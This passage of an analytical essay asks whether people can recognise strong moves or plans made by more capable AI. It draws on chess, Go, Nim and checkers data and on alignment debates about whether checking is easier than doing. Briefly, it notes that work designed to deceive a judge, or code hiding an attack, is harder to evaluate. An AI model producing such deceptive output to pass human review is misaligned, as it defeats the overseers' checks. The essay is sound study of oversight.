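of positions. Now let a professional who errs only where there is a single best move disagree with a perfect engine in half of all positions. Errors account for the remaining 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. The professional's error rate is about 17%, a third of what Leech's argument implies.

The 50% figure also isn't a safe minimum because it describes the network's first choice, and AlphaGo Zero searches ahead from that choice before it moves. Some of the disagreements are therefore with moves that the full program would have rejected. But a professional and the network can also agree on a wrong move, so the true error rate could be higher than the disagreement suggests. A useful comparison would be how often two professionals choose the same move. If that is also about half, disagreement with the engine is weak evidence that the engine is better.

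In reply to a reader, Leech also acknowledged that his argument treats a game as a set of independent moves. This is a problem because two players may intend the same pair of exchanges in a different order. They disagree on the first move, and possibly on the next few, yet reach the same position. Move 37 was partly a case of this, since KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit one exchange later.

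The reader had also objected that people play for enjoyment and style as well as to win. Leech asked how much of the disagreement this could explain, and pointed out that the stakes in AlphaGo's famous matches were very high. This answers the objection well for those matches, but a professional who aims for a larger margin will still differ from an engine built only to win.

Steps 4 and 5 are more plausible, but Go's feedback, though quick and objective, is not as good as it looks. A game between professionals shows only which of them played better. If they all share a mistaken belief about the fifth line, nobody loses by holding it, and the mistake can survive for centuries. Some slower fields test people against reality rather than against each other. An engineer's bridge, for example, stands or falls whatever other engineers believe.

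Even if corrected, the argument would concern only the moves people find. I think Leech can make a weaker point. Professionals still missed strong moves after centuries of study in favourable conditions, so it would be surprising if managers or ministers missed none.

### What the judge knows and can check matters more than size

Nim is a game that people can judge perfectly however large it gets. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

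With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, a player has 12 legal moves, and only one wins. To find it, the player writes each heap in binary and adds the columns without carrying. A column with an odd number of ones gives 1, and one with an even number gives 0.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First heap | 3 = 011 | 1 = 001 |
| Second heap | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third heap | 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
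| Sum without carrying | 010 | 000 |

The winning move takes two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5 and makes the sum zero. The opponent's next move must change exactly one heap, which flips at least one binary digit and makes the sum nonzero. The player can then always restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column that has an odd number of 1s, and reducing that heap to the size that makes every column even. The empty board also has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually takes the last counter.

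A game with twenty heaps of up to a billion counters each has about (10^9)^20, or 10^180, positions, compared with about 2 × 10^170 in Go. (This counts reorderings of the same heaps separately, just as the Go figure includes rotated boards.) A player may have billions of legal moves, of which at most 20 win, but a judge can check any move with the same rule. A billion takes 30 binary digits, so the sum involves 20 rows of 30 digits and takes perhaps a quarter of an hour with a pencil.

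A judge who didn't know the rule would mostly be guessing between two moves in such a position, and the recognition gap would be nearly 50 points. Teaching the rule takes a few lines and reduces the gap to zero. So a game can be enormous without being hard to judge, if the judge knows a rule like this.

Nim may be a special case, since nobody has found a comparable rule for chess or Go. Computer scientists have proved that no method can quickly work out the winner on every board in a version of chess that extends to boards of any size. Chess endings with few pieces are the opposite of Nim, because they are small but hard. Nim is a counterexample to the claim that size must widen the gap, but the games people actually play could still show that pattern. People may keep playing chess and Go because nobody can reduce them to a rule.

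With Nim's rule, finding the winning move is almost as easy as checking it. But Leike argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Buyers can compare smartphones that they could not build, and employers can assess work in less time than it takes to do. Sports spectators can tell who is ahead and which plays are impressive, though most cannot play as well as the professionals. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds Sudoku, where filling in the grid may take an hour but checking it means looking for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

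Leike also has some data. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviews take about 12. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on

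0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of them. Agreement is also different from accuracy, because two committees can share a prejudice. The figure shows that reviewers respond to something in the papers, and leaves open whether they recognise the better research.

Games are a difficult case for Leike. He grants that judging a chess position well can be hard, and the professionals who watched AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol could not tell who was ahead. Spectators can easily see who has won once a game ends, but a recognition test involves judging a single move in the middle.

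There is a more basic problem with using his principle against Yudkowsky. Leike compares checking with finding, whereas the question here is whether checking gets harder as complexity grows. Both can be true. Suppose an engine claims that a chess move wins by force, and supplies a complete plan with an answer to every possible reply. Over eight turns, four by each side, the judge no longer has to consider alternatives to the engine's own moves. With 35 options per turn, that reduces the number of lines from 35^8, or about 2 trillion, to

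35^4 = 1,500,625

Checking is more than a million times easier than searching, but it is still too much for a person to do by hand. The same calculation for Go, with 250 options per turn, leaves 250^4, or about 4 billion, lines to check. Over a full chess game of 80 turns, the plan would still contain about 10^62 lines. In every case the number of lines to check is only the square root of the number in a full search, but it still grows with the number of options and turns.

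In practice, a judge can recognise a strong move when the reason for it is short enough to follow, such as Nim's rule or a chess player's remark that the king has no escape squares. Leike's principle helps wherever a short and correct reason exists. Sudoku always has one, since the finished grid can be checked against the rules. As far as anyone knows, most individual moves in chess and Go have no such reason.

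Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given scrawl is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted dog. He also warns that work may be much harder to judge if its maker designed it to deceive the judge. He says he does not know how much easier checking still is than doing the work when the judge cannot try things out. For example, reviewers who fear that a program contains a hidden attack cannot simply run it to find out. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, he claimed only that checking is easier for many of the tasks people care about.

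John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks even this is far too optimistic. His *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) responds to Paul Christiano, who has defended a similar principle. Wentworth says that if he researched the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator in his house in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers do not know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them.

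One of Wentworth's examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools its hot side with air from the room and blows that air outdoors, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Unlike the 10th-century observer, the buyer knows about electricity and compressed gases and can feel cold air coming out of the front, but even that may not be enough to choose the better of two machines. Wentworth and Christiano have argued at length about how bad the single-hose design is, which gives some support to Wentworth's view that such products are hard to evaluate.

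In the discussion that followed, Wentworth added cases where the judge has no usable standard. Someone buying a refrigerator may not know their own long-term preferences well enough to recognise a proof that one model suits them best. In another case, a hundred people each make one part of an expensive product that fails on launch. Even afterwards, the person who made one connector may not be able to tell whether they did their job properly.

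Some of these examples bear less directly on recognition than others. When every refrigerator in the shop has the same hidden fault, buyers cannot choose a better one because nobody offers it, whereas a recognition test would include it among the options. But Wentworth thinks manufacturers do not offer a better one because buyers would not notice the difference. He has not measured how often buyers fail in this way, and he says that his view could be tested but that doing so would be very expensive.

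Readers made two good replies. One said that when he looked into popular products, he mostly found clever features he had not appreciated, and that buyers can do well without finding every improvement. Others pointed out that a careful reviewer can send back work that is too hard to check and ask for something simpler. This keeps out bad work, but a reviewer who approves only what comes with reasons they can follow will also reject strong moves that have no such reasons.

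Neither Wentworth nor Leike thinks judges fail because there are too many options. They disagree about how much people know about what they are buying or approving. If Wentworth is right, people making real-world decisions do not know what to look at, whereas chess players at least agree on what counts as winning. The gap could then be widest in the real world, as Yudkowsky expects.

### Lessons from games do not carry over

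Games might also mislead us about the value of planning far ahead. In chess, a plan 20 moves deep works if the calculation is correct, because nothing outside the board interferes. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that planning that far ahead helps much less in the real world. The further ahead anyone predicts, the more the outcome depends on chance and on many other people's choices. Past some point, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

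Their main comparison is with weather forecasting, where large computer models beat simpler methods by a wide margin over days or weeks and lose the advantage after that. The mathematics of chaotic systems shows why. If a small error doubles every *d* days, a forecast that starts with error *e* becomes useless, at error *E*, after

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. Suppose errors double every two days. Halving the initial error buys two more days. Making it a thousand times smaller buys only about 20, since 1,000 is roughly 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Enormous improvements in measurement and computing therefore extend the forecast by a modest fixed amount.

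Barak and Edelman apply this to a company that could use AI in two ways. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that has no short justification. They compare such a strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. The only full explanation is a vast tree of moves, so the company would have to follow the AI blindly.

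Barak and Edelman doubt that strategies of this second kind are worth much. A plan that depends on a long series of exact replies will fail when a supplier goes bankrupt or a government falls. Plans that work should be robust and fairly simple, so people can understand them. They add that a complex system can often explain its reasoning to a simpler judge, just as lecturers teach undergraduates quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. They also argue that a fully automated firm would have to outperform a human chief executive aided by AI engineers and advisers, which is harder than outperforming unaided people.

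They are closer to Yudkowsky on recognition than their conclusion suggests. They argue that people can test a bridge design before building it, but that nobody can assess a national or corporate strategy with confidence until somebody carries it out. They also observe that chess experts often understand AlphaZero's moves only by the end of the game, which is too late for anyone who had to approve the move.

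Luck may make strong moves harder to recognise while making recognition matter less. If luck dominates the outcome, the better of two plans has only a slightly higher chance of success, and that difference is hard to see, even from results. Suppose one plan succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. Someone would need to try each plan about 1,600 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No company launches that many comparable products, so a company's directors could have a recognition gap close to 50 points on such choices. Each wrong choice would lower their chance of success by only five percentage points.

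Barak and Edelman's other evidence is weaker. They cite Swedish army tests on which future chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and future doctors about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information were the key to long-term leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But firms choose leaders for many other reasons, including connections and a willingness to take the job. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85, which if anything suggests that cognitive ability is useful in larger and more complex organisations.

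One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. This is partly fair, because their argument is about averages, and a rare plan with a huge payoff could matter more than the average. But the objection does not show that such plans are likely, and anyone who claims that one exists should give a reason to think so.

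Part of their case is also out of date. In 2022 they could write that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaZero, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Wei now says it finally works in a general sense. It works best where a computer can check the results, but people may still be unable to check the individual steps. In Go, the final score is easy to count, and that was enough to train AlphaGo Zero, which then played moves that professionals struggled to assess.

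In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that games are a misleading guide to what AI can do elsewhere because games reward speed, which seldom brings a comparable advantage in other fields. They think people are already close to the limit of achievable performance in many fields, because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not do much better than people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion, where the evidence is already disputed.

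If people are near the limit, they have few strong moves left to miss, so the claim bears directly on the recognition gap. Critics have attacked it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) cites new mathematical proofs and the prediction of protein shapes, where it says people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Neither field involves time pressure, and in both the apparent limit on what was possible turned out to be a limit on human ability. The essay also questions whether we can tell how random the world is, since what looks like chance may have causes we do not yet understand.

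These are good counterexamples to the claim about limits. They also suggest that Leike is right about recognition, because people were far behind AI in finding these answers but much less so in recognising them. Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in the laboratory, and mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) accepts that chaos limits forecasting but predicts that AI will become far better than people at most other things, with chess and mathematics as early examples. I find this more convincing than either side's general claim.

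The history of chess also counts against relying on human and AI teams. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person with an engine could beat an engine alone, and Kasparov went on defending such teams until at least 2017. *AI is not normal technology* says that people stopped contributing to these teams' play around 2013. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared. Overruling an engine helps only if the person recognises when the engine is wrong, and at some point players' corrections presumably did more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that we should not generalise from fields like chess.

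Kapoor and Narayanan's later writing has not changed this part of their view. In May 2026, they restated their position on a website that shares the essay's title. They based their economic predictions on how slowly organisations adopt new technology, and their views about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology. Neither argument depends on the claim about games, so someone could accept both and still think that AI will find plans that people cannot recognise.

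A case on the same website shows how much judges depend on access to information. Google had announced that a team of AI agents built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that Google had not released the code, the instructions or the record of the agents' work, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had written the system or copied it from the internet. Without that information, experts could not have judged something much simpler either.

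Narayanan may also expect people to rely on AI more than the essay suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he predicts that chief executives will hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. If that account is accurate, he disagrees considerably with Barak and Edelman, who doubt that a sensible board would blindly trust an AI chief executive. Such reliance would also make recognition more important, because somebody would still have to decide when to defer.

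### What each answer predicts

These views are partly compatible. Nim can be easy to judge at any size while Go is harder to judge than chess, and chance can make mistakes matter less in business strategy without making them matter less in medicine. But the views lead us to expect different evidence. Their proponents did not write predictions for a recognition test, so the table gives what each view most naturally implies.

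| What to test | If complexity widens the gap | If knowledge and checking matter more | If games are a poor guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder positions within one game | People recognise strong moves less often as positions require more calculation | The gap widens mainly where people lack a concept or a short way to check | The gap may widen, but this says little about real decisions |
| Larger games compared with smaller ones | The gap is wider in Go than in chess, and wider in chess than in checkers | The gap follows how well people understand each game, with no steady trend by size | Any trend between games stops at the edge of the board |
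| Explanation and training | Both help, but less as complexity grows | Both close much of the gap, if the reasons are correct and short enough to check | Plans worth following usually have reasons that people can understand |
| Problems without fixed rules | The gap is widest, and people reject plans that would have worked | The gap is narrow for a proof and wide for a strategy that nobody can test | People often cannot tell which plan is better, but usually lose little by choosing the wrong one |

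## Whether harder positions within one game widen the gap

Chess and Go differ in their rules, players and engine quality as well as in complexity. Comparing easy and hard positions within chess keeps most of these other factors the same, so it is the best first test for an effect of complexity. Several large studies have made this comparison, and all found that people choose worse moves in harder positions. It is much less clear that people also get worse at judging between two moves they are shown.

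### Errors in solved positions

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided unreliable engine scores by studying only chess positions with at most six pieces, counting the kings. Tablebases cover all of these positions, so every error is known for certain. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move can make those worse.

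This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. They focused on amateur games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

Their main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are errors. If a position has *n* legal moves and *b* of them are errors, then

β = *b*/*n*

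A player who moved at random would make an error with probability β. Real players do much better, and a simple model describes how much. Suppose that a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular error. The error rate is then

β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β)

The best fit to the data has *c* at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the masters.

Take a position with 20 legal moves. If 10 of them are errors, β is 0.5 and the model gives

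amateur: 0.5 / (15 − 14 × 0.5) = 6.25%

master: 0.5 / (100 − 99 × 0.5) ≈ 1%

If 18 of the 20 are errors, β is 0.9 and the model gives

amateur: 0.9 / (15 − 14 × 0.9) = 37.5%

master: 0.9 / (100 − 99 × 0.9) ≈ 8.3%

So a master in the second position errs more often than an amateur in the first. The records show the same pattern. On the amateur server, players rated 1200 made fewer errors at any given β than players rated 1800 made when β was 0.2 higher. A 600-point lead means an expected score of about 0.97 per game, so the stronger player would win almost every time. In the tournament data, players rated 2700 erred more often at a β of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3, although online and tournament ratings are not on the same scale.

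The comparison with 600 rating points depends partly on units, since 0.2 is a fifth of the range of β. But the researchers also tried to predict individual errors, using a sample of amateur moves in which half were errors. Predictions based on β alone were right 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the players' ratings, 53% for the time left on the clock and 50% for guessing. Using every measure of difficulty raised accuracy to 75%, and adding ratings and time did not improve it further. Skill still matters, because among moves from the same position, a player's rating predicted errors with 62% accuracy.

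Stronger players made errors more often than weaker ones in several common positions. In each published example, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose, so the stronger players had nothing to gain by giving the win away. Anderson and colleagues do not explain these cases. Perhaps stronger players have learned a rule of thumb that fails there, like the chess beginner's rule about rook's pawns. If so, they might reject the winning move even when shown it, but we can't tell from the data.

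### More errors to choose from, or harder judgements?

The fitted curve has an odd consequence for recognition. Suppose somebody shows a player one sound move and one error, and the player still favours the sound move by the same factor *c*. The player then picks it with probability

*c* / (*c* + 1)

which is 15/16, or about 94%, for an amateur and 100/101, or about 99%, for a master. Neither figure depends on β. In the example above, the amateur's error rate rises sixfold between the two positions, from 6.25% to 37.5%, but the recognition gap is about 6 points in both. The amateur is just as good at telling a sound move from an error, and goes wrong more often because there are more errors to choose from.

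The clearest result on position difficulty is therefore compatible with a recognition gap that does not widen. The study also found that a higher rating reduced the error rate by roughly the same proportion at every level of β, which is about what we would expect if skill changes *c* and difficulty changes only the number of errors available.

However, the curve averages over thousands of positions. Anderson and colleagues also compared positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of errors among them, and therefore the same β. By looking one turn further ahead, they could still predict who would go wrong with about 70% accuracy, so something other than β must make some of these positions harder.

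The researchers found that in positions with only one sound move, players erred more often when their errors were hard to punish, meaning that many of the opponent's replies would also have been errors. An error that only one precise reply refutes looks much like a sound move. It would probably also fool a judge who saw it next to the sound move, so the recognition gap may well widen in these positions. But in positions with only one error, players erred less often when that error was hard to punish, and the researchers leave this as an open question.

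Anderson and colleagues also ran an online quiz in which each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. Participants were told that White had made an error in one of the positions and had to say which. About 720 people gave roughly 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' model. The quiz resembles a recognition test, but participants did not see the moves. They were judging how dangerous each position was, and could do well without knowing the right move in either.

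### How hard the engine has to work

Positions with six pieces are a small and unusual part of chess. For ordinary positions, researchers can measure complexity by the number of continuations an engine has to examine to search to a fixed depth.

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) applied this to 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games. Every player was rated at least 2500 and had at least two hours for the game. The researchers dropped each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often know by heart. Stockfish had to examine an average of 6.5 million positions to search to a depth of 24.

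The professionals played Stockfish's first choice 56.5% of the time. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points for each extra million positions the engine had to examine, or by 0.6 points after the researchers accounted for thinking time, time left and the difference in value between the two best moves. The number of positions examined had a standard deviation of 7.6 million, so when a position was one standard deviation harder than average, the share was about 7 points lower, or about 4 with those adjustments.

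Disagreeing with an engine is not always an error, but Sunde and colleagues also found that players' moves lost more value as complexity grew, by roughly one centipawn per extra million positions. Though small, this increase means that the lower agreement in complex positions does not come only from choices between equally strong moves.

The result for the number of legal moves is similar. Agreement with the engine was about 6 points lower for every ten extra legal moves, or about 4 points lower after adjustments. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the one for blunder potential, because a player with 40 legal moves has more ways to miss the best one than a player with 30, while a judge in a recognition test always chooses between two moves.

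Another of their measures is closer to the task in a recognition test. When the best move was worth a full pawn more than the second best, players found it about 15 percentage points more often than when the two were equal. People seem to choose better when the difference is larger, as the idea of a player's resolution implies. Yet the average loss was slightly larger in these positions, because players who missed the best move lost more. The ranking of positions by difficulty can therefore depend on whether it uses the average loss or how often players find the best move.

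The professionals also played worse moves when they thought for longer. Each extra minute was associated with a drop of 2.3 points in agreement with the engine, and of 1.6 points among positions of similar complexity. Players think longer when they are unsure, so this does not mean that thinking longer makes their moves worse. It does suggest that neither search effort nor the difference between the best moves captures everything that makes a position difficult for a person.

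The effort an engine spends on a position might measure difficulty specific to humans, or difficulty for any player of limited strength. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, separated these possibilities using 106,391 professional moves. They had a weakened version of Stockfish, playing at a rating of about 2700, choose a move in each of the same positions. A much stronger version then graded both moves.

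The two moves received the same grade in about 60% of positions. For each extra second the strong engine needed, the share of positions with different grades rose by 0.28 percentage points. Cases where the human did better accounted for 0.12 points of that rise and cases where the human did worse for 0.15 (the figures are rounded), so the human's net disadvantage grew by only about 0.03 points. When the researchers measured the loss in pawns, they found no significant effect of complexity on the difference.

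People choose worse moves in complex positions, but so does a program of the same strength, by about the same amount. This makes it less likely that complexity exposes a specifically human weakness in recognising good moves. The simplest explanation is that neither can search far enough. When someone has to approve a much stronger engine's move, the gap in quality between that move and their own choice is still wider in complex positions, but it would also be wider for a weaker engine in the same role.

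### The entropy of a line of play

The measures so far describe a single decision. To judge a move whose benefit comes later, a person also has to follow the moves after it, and Barthelemy proposes a measure for the whole line. The entropy of a line is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance that his simulated player picks every move in it correctly. With Δ as the difference between the two best moves at each turn and Δ₀ as the player's resolution, it works out as a sum over the turns:

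*S* = Σ log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

An entropy of zero means that every move is obvious. Each extra bit halves the chance of getting the whole line right.

Consider a line of eight turns, four by each side, in which the best move is always worth 50 centipawns more than the second best. For an expert with a resolution of 10 centipawns, each turn contributes log₂(1 + e^(−5)), or about 0.01 bits. For a beginner with a resolution of 100, each turn contributes log₂(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.68 bits. The totals are:

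| Player | Resolution | Entropy of the line | Chance of picking every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 centipawns | about 0.1 bits | 95% |
| Intermediate | 50 centipawns | 3.6 bits | 8% |
| Beginner | 100 centipawns | 5.5 bits | 2% |

If the differences between moves shrink from 50 centipawns to 10, the expert's entropy rises to 3.6 bits and the chance of getting the whole line right drops from 95% to 8%. An expert's accuracy can therefore fall this far within one game, even if the number of legal moves and the length of the line stay the same.

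Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He treats 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely possibilities, as roughly what a person can handle. His simulated experts mostly stayed below this limit, except in the roughly 64% of positions where neither side was ahead by more than a pawn.

These results depend on resolutions that Barthelemy assumed and did not test on judges. The model also uses only the two best moves at each turn, so a choice among six good moves counts as no harder than a choice between two.

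A more serious problem for our question is that entropy is highest when the choice does not matter. If the two best moves are equal on all eight turns, every player has the maximum entropy of 8 bits, even though a player who departs from the engine's line at the first turn loses nothing. Entropy measures how hard it is to reproduce a line, and much of that difficulty can come from pairs of equally good moves, which a recognition test would leave out.

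### Positions that are equal only for engines

Blunder potential, search effort and entropy come from perfect play or from an engine's scores. Park (2026) instead starts from people's results in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Park collected 1,661 opening positions that Lichess players often reached and that Stockfish scored within 10 centipawns of equality. These positions occurred about 16 million times in the games sampled from October 2025. If Stockfish's evaluations were a good guide for people, equally strong opponents should score about the same as White or Black.

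After allowing for the players' ratings, Park found that some positions favoured White and others Black. The effects were usually small, about two percentage points of White's expected score. To check that they were not noise, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and measured each position's effect in each group. The first group's results predicted the second's with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean the effects carried over in full and 0 not at all. The pattern from October also reappeared in games from June 2026.

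In 71 positions, both groups showed a bias of at least five percentage points in the same direction. A bias of that size is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage. Some of these positions are full of tactical traps, but others are quiet, with no immediate threats. The side that scored worse also took longer to move, by about 67% in the most lopsided positions.

Both players in a position see the same board and the same tree of possible continuations. If one of them finds the position harder, the size of the tree cannot be the reason. Perhaps one side has an obvious plan, while the other needs a move that works only if several precise moves follow it.

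Preparation is another explanation that Park cannot rule out. Players choose their openings, and those who aim for a particular position may have studied it beforehand. They would then move faster and score better even if the position were equally hard for both sides. Park compared positions only within the same opening, which removes part of this effect, and plans an experiment that assigns players to sides at random. Until then, the results show that an engine's score leaves out something that matters to people, but not whether it is a property of the position or of the players. Park also did not measure the quality of individual moves.

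Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that at almost any engine score, a human player did 2–3% worse when it was their own turn to move than when it was their opponent's. The effect was absent in games between computers. The researchers' explanation is that the player to move has the first opportunity to blunder.

They also found that human players steered games into positions with fewer reasonable moves than engines did, and towards earlier resolutions. People who consulted engines but made the final choice themselves did the same, and their games averaged about 6 analysed moves after turn 60, compared with about 30 in games between engines playing alone. Records of human play may therefore contain too few of the open, slow positions that an engine would aim for. A person approving an engine's moves could not avoid those positions, so error rates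 from human games may be a poor guide to how well that person would do.

### Small endings that defeat grandmasters

Tablebases show most clearly that a position's difficulty depends little on how many positions the game has. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, extended them to positions with five pieces. *can we solve chess one day* (2010), a post on a computer science blog, reports that he compared facing one to "playing chess against God". The tables showed that certain endings believed for centuries to be drawn were not. According to the software company ChessBase, each five-piece ending has between 212 and 335 million positions, a tiny fraction of the total for chess.

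The ending of king and queen against king and rook is smaller still. There are at most

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ≈ 15 million

ways to place four pieces on a chessboard, and twice as many positions once we count whose turn it is. Connect Four has about 150,000 times as many. The side with the queen normally wins, and with perfect play it needs at most 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate.

In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win this ending against Belle, which defended with the help of a tablebase. He had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In the first game, Browne conceded a draw under this rule after 45 moves (DavidMMIX, *Browne v Belle*). He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50 (Rubery, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*). Browne knew more about the ending in the second game, although it was just as large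 as in the first.

His winning method relied on zugzwang, where a player would be safe if they could pass but has to make a move that spoils their position. DavidMMIX points out that Browne used it repeatedly over the last 16 moves. Players can learn this concept, and it replaces a long calculation with a series of short goals.

Rubery suggests that the ending seems fairly easy in tournaments only because defenders seldom know how to make it difficult. He credits grandmaster John Nunn with identifying one useful method, the "third-rank defence", in which the rook stands on the third row from the edge and keeps the attacking king away. In Rubery's example, perfect play forces checkmate in 19 moves, but he wonders how many players would be confident of winning it.

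Experts had also misjudged whole endings. In the 19th century, Kling and Horwitz published a defensive position for a knight against two bishops that players long regarded as a draw. In 1972, a contributor to the endgame magazine EG worked out that the bishops could force the defender out of one corner, but thought the defender could probably set up a similar position in another. Belle's analysis showed that the bishops win anyway, apart from some exceptional positions, and that this can take up to 66 moves without a capture.

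Later tables contain much longer wins. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) describes a 243-move win for a rook and knight against two knights. With seven pieces on the board, the record for a forced checkmate later reached 549 moves. For about 500 of them, the pieces move around the board without visible progress, and then Black suddenly cannot avoid losing material. Someone judging a move near the beginning would see almost no sign of whether it was a good one.

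Nim, where a short rule settles positions in games larger than Go, is the reverse of these endings. Together they make it hard to believe that the number of positions causes the difficulty. The number of possible courses of play is a better candidate. If the side with the queen has about 20 options per turn and the side with the rook about 10, then 30 moves by each side give

(20 × 10)^30 ≈ 10^69

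courses of play, even though they all pass through the same 30 million positions. A computer can work backwards from the checkmates and store each position once. A person has to look forwards, and people in the four-in-a-row experiments typically planned only four to six turns ahead. What seems to defeat them in these endings is the distance to the benefit, in the absence of any concept that breaks the journey into stages.

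Almost all of this evidence concerns finding strong moves, since Browne and the players in the large databases had to choose their own. One annotated game on ChessBase's website comes closer to testing recognition. In an ending with queens and a single pawn, Leonid Shamkovich had a won position against Heinz Wirthensohn and moved his queen. Shamkovich and another grandmaster, Pal Benko, marked the move with an exclamation mark, the sign for a strong move. Analysis with Belle showed that the queen move threw away the win, which any of three simple king moves would have kept.

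Benko's verdict is stronger evidence than Shamkovich's, because Shamkovich was judging his own move. But this is a single case that somebody wrote about because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often experts make such mistakes.

Tablebases would make a proper test fairly easy. Researchers could draw won positions at random, show each judge one move that keeps the win and one that does not, and sort the answers by how long the win takes. If amateurs scored about 94% at every length, as a constant *c* implies, then harder positions would not widen the recognition gap. Benko's mistake and the way the longest wins look to people suggest that scores would fall well below that, perhaps close to 50% when the win is hundreds of moves away.

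## Whether more complex games show wider gaps

Studies of chess alone cannot show whether people recognise strong moves less often in larger games. The natural approach is to order the games by size and compare how experts in each judged programs' unusual moves.

Even the order is uncertain. Backgammon is a race in which dice determine how far the players' pieces can move. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, puts it at over 10^20 positions, about as many as checkers and far fewer than chess. But a turn can begin with 21 different throws, each of which allows about 20 legal moves, and a game usually lasts 50 to 60 turns. That gives roughly

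(21 × 20)^55 ≈ 10^144

courses of play, compared with 10^124 for chess. If we count only the players' choices and take the dice as given, the figure drops to 20^55, or about 10^72. Backgammon can therefore come out smaller or larger than chess. The other board games keep the same order on both counts: checkers, chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Go.

### A verdict in checkers

In 1990 Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, played 14 games against Marion Tinsley, who lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook team, moved the pieces for the program. In *Marion Tinsley* (1996), he recalls that he had barely let go of the piece on Chinook's tenth move of the tenth game when Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that."

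Chinook was searching 20 moves ahead, and its score showed an advantage. Several moves later the score dropped to even, then turned against Chinook, and the team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he had seen to the end of the game and knew by move 11 that he would win. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find that its tenth move was a losing one.

Tinsley was judging a move that somebody else had just made, before anyone could know the result, so this is close to a recognition test. But he recognised a program's error, which is different from recognising a strong move that looks wrong. Schaeffer also chose the story because it was remarkable, and he says Tinsley was rarely wrong but gives no count. Two years later, Tinsley himself made a weak move at move ten. According to The Spectator (1992), it led to the first win by a program against a human world champion in an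 official title match in any game of the mind.

Over three matches against the checkers program Chinook, Tinsley won five games, lost two and drew 52. Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so even a perfect program could not have beaten a player like Tinsley often. This narrow gap in a small game is consistent with the gap growing with game size. However, it is equally consistent with the view that knowledge matters most, because Schaeffer attributes Tinsley's judgement to experience. One acquaintance said that the young Tinsley had studied checkers for eight hours a day, five days a week, and Tinsley could recite games from the 1940s move by move. Other checkers players still had things to learn from programs. Schaeffer told Discover in 2012 that computers had revolutionised how people play checkers, chess, bridge and backgammon.

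### Backgammon players change their minds

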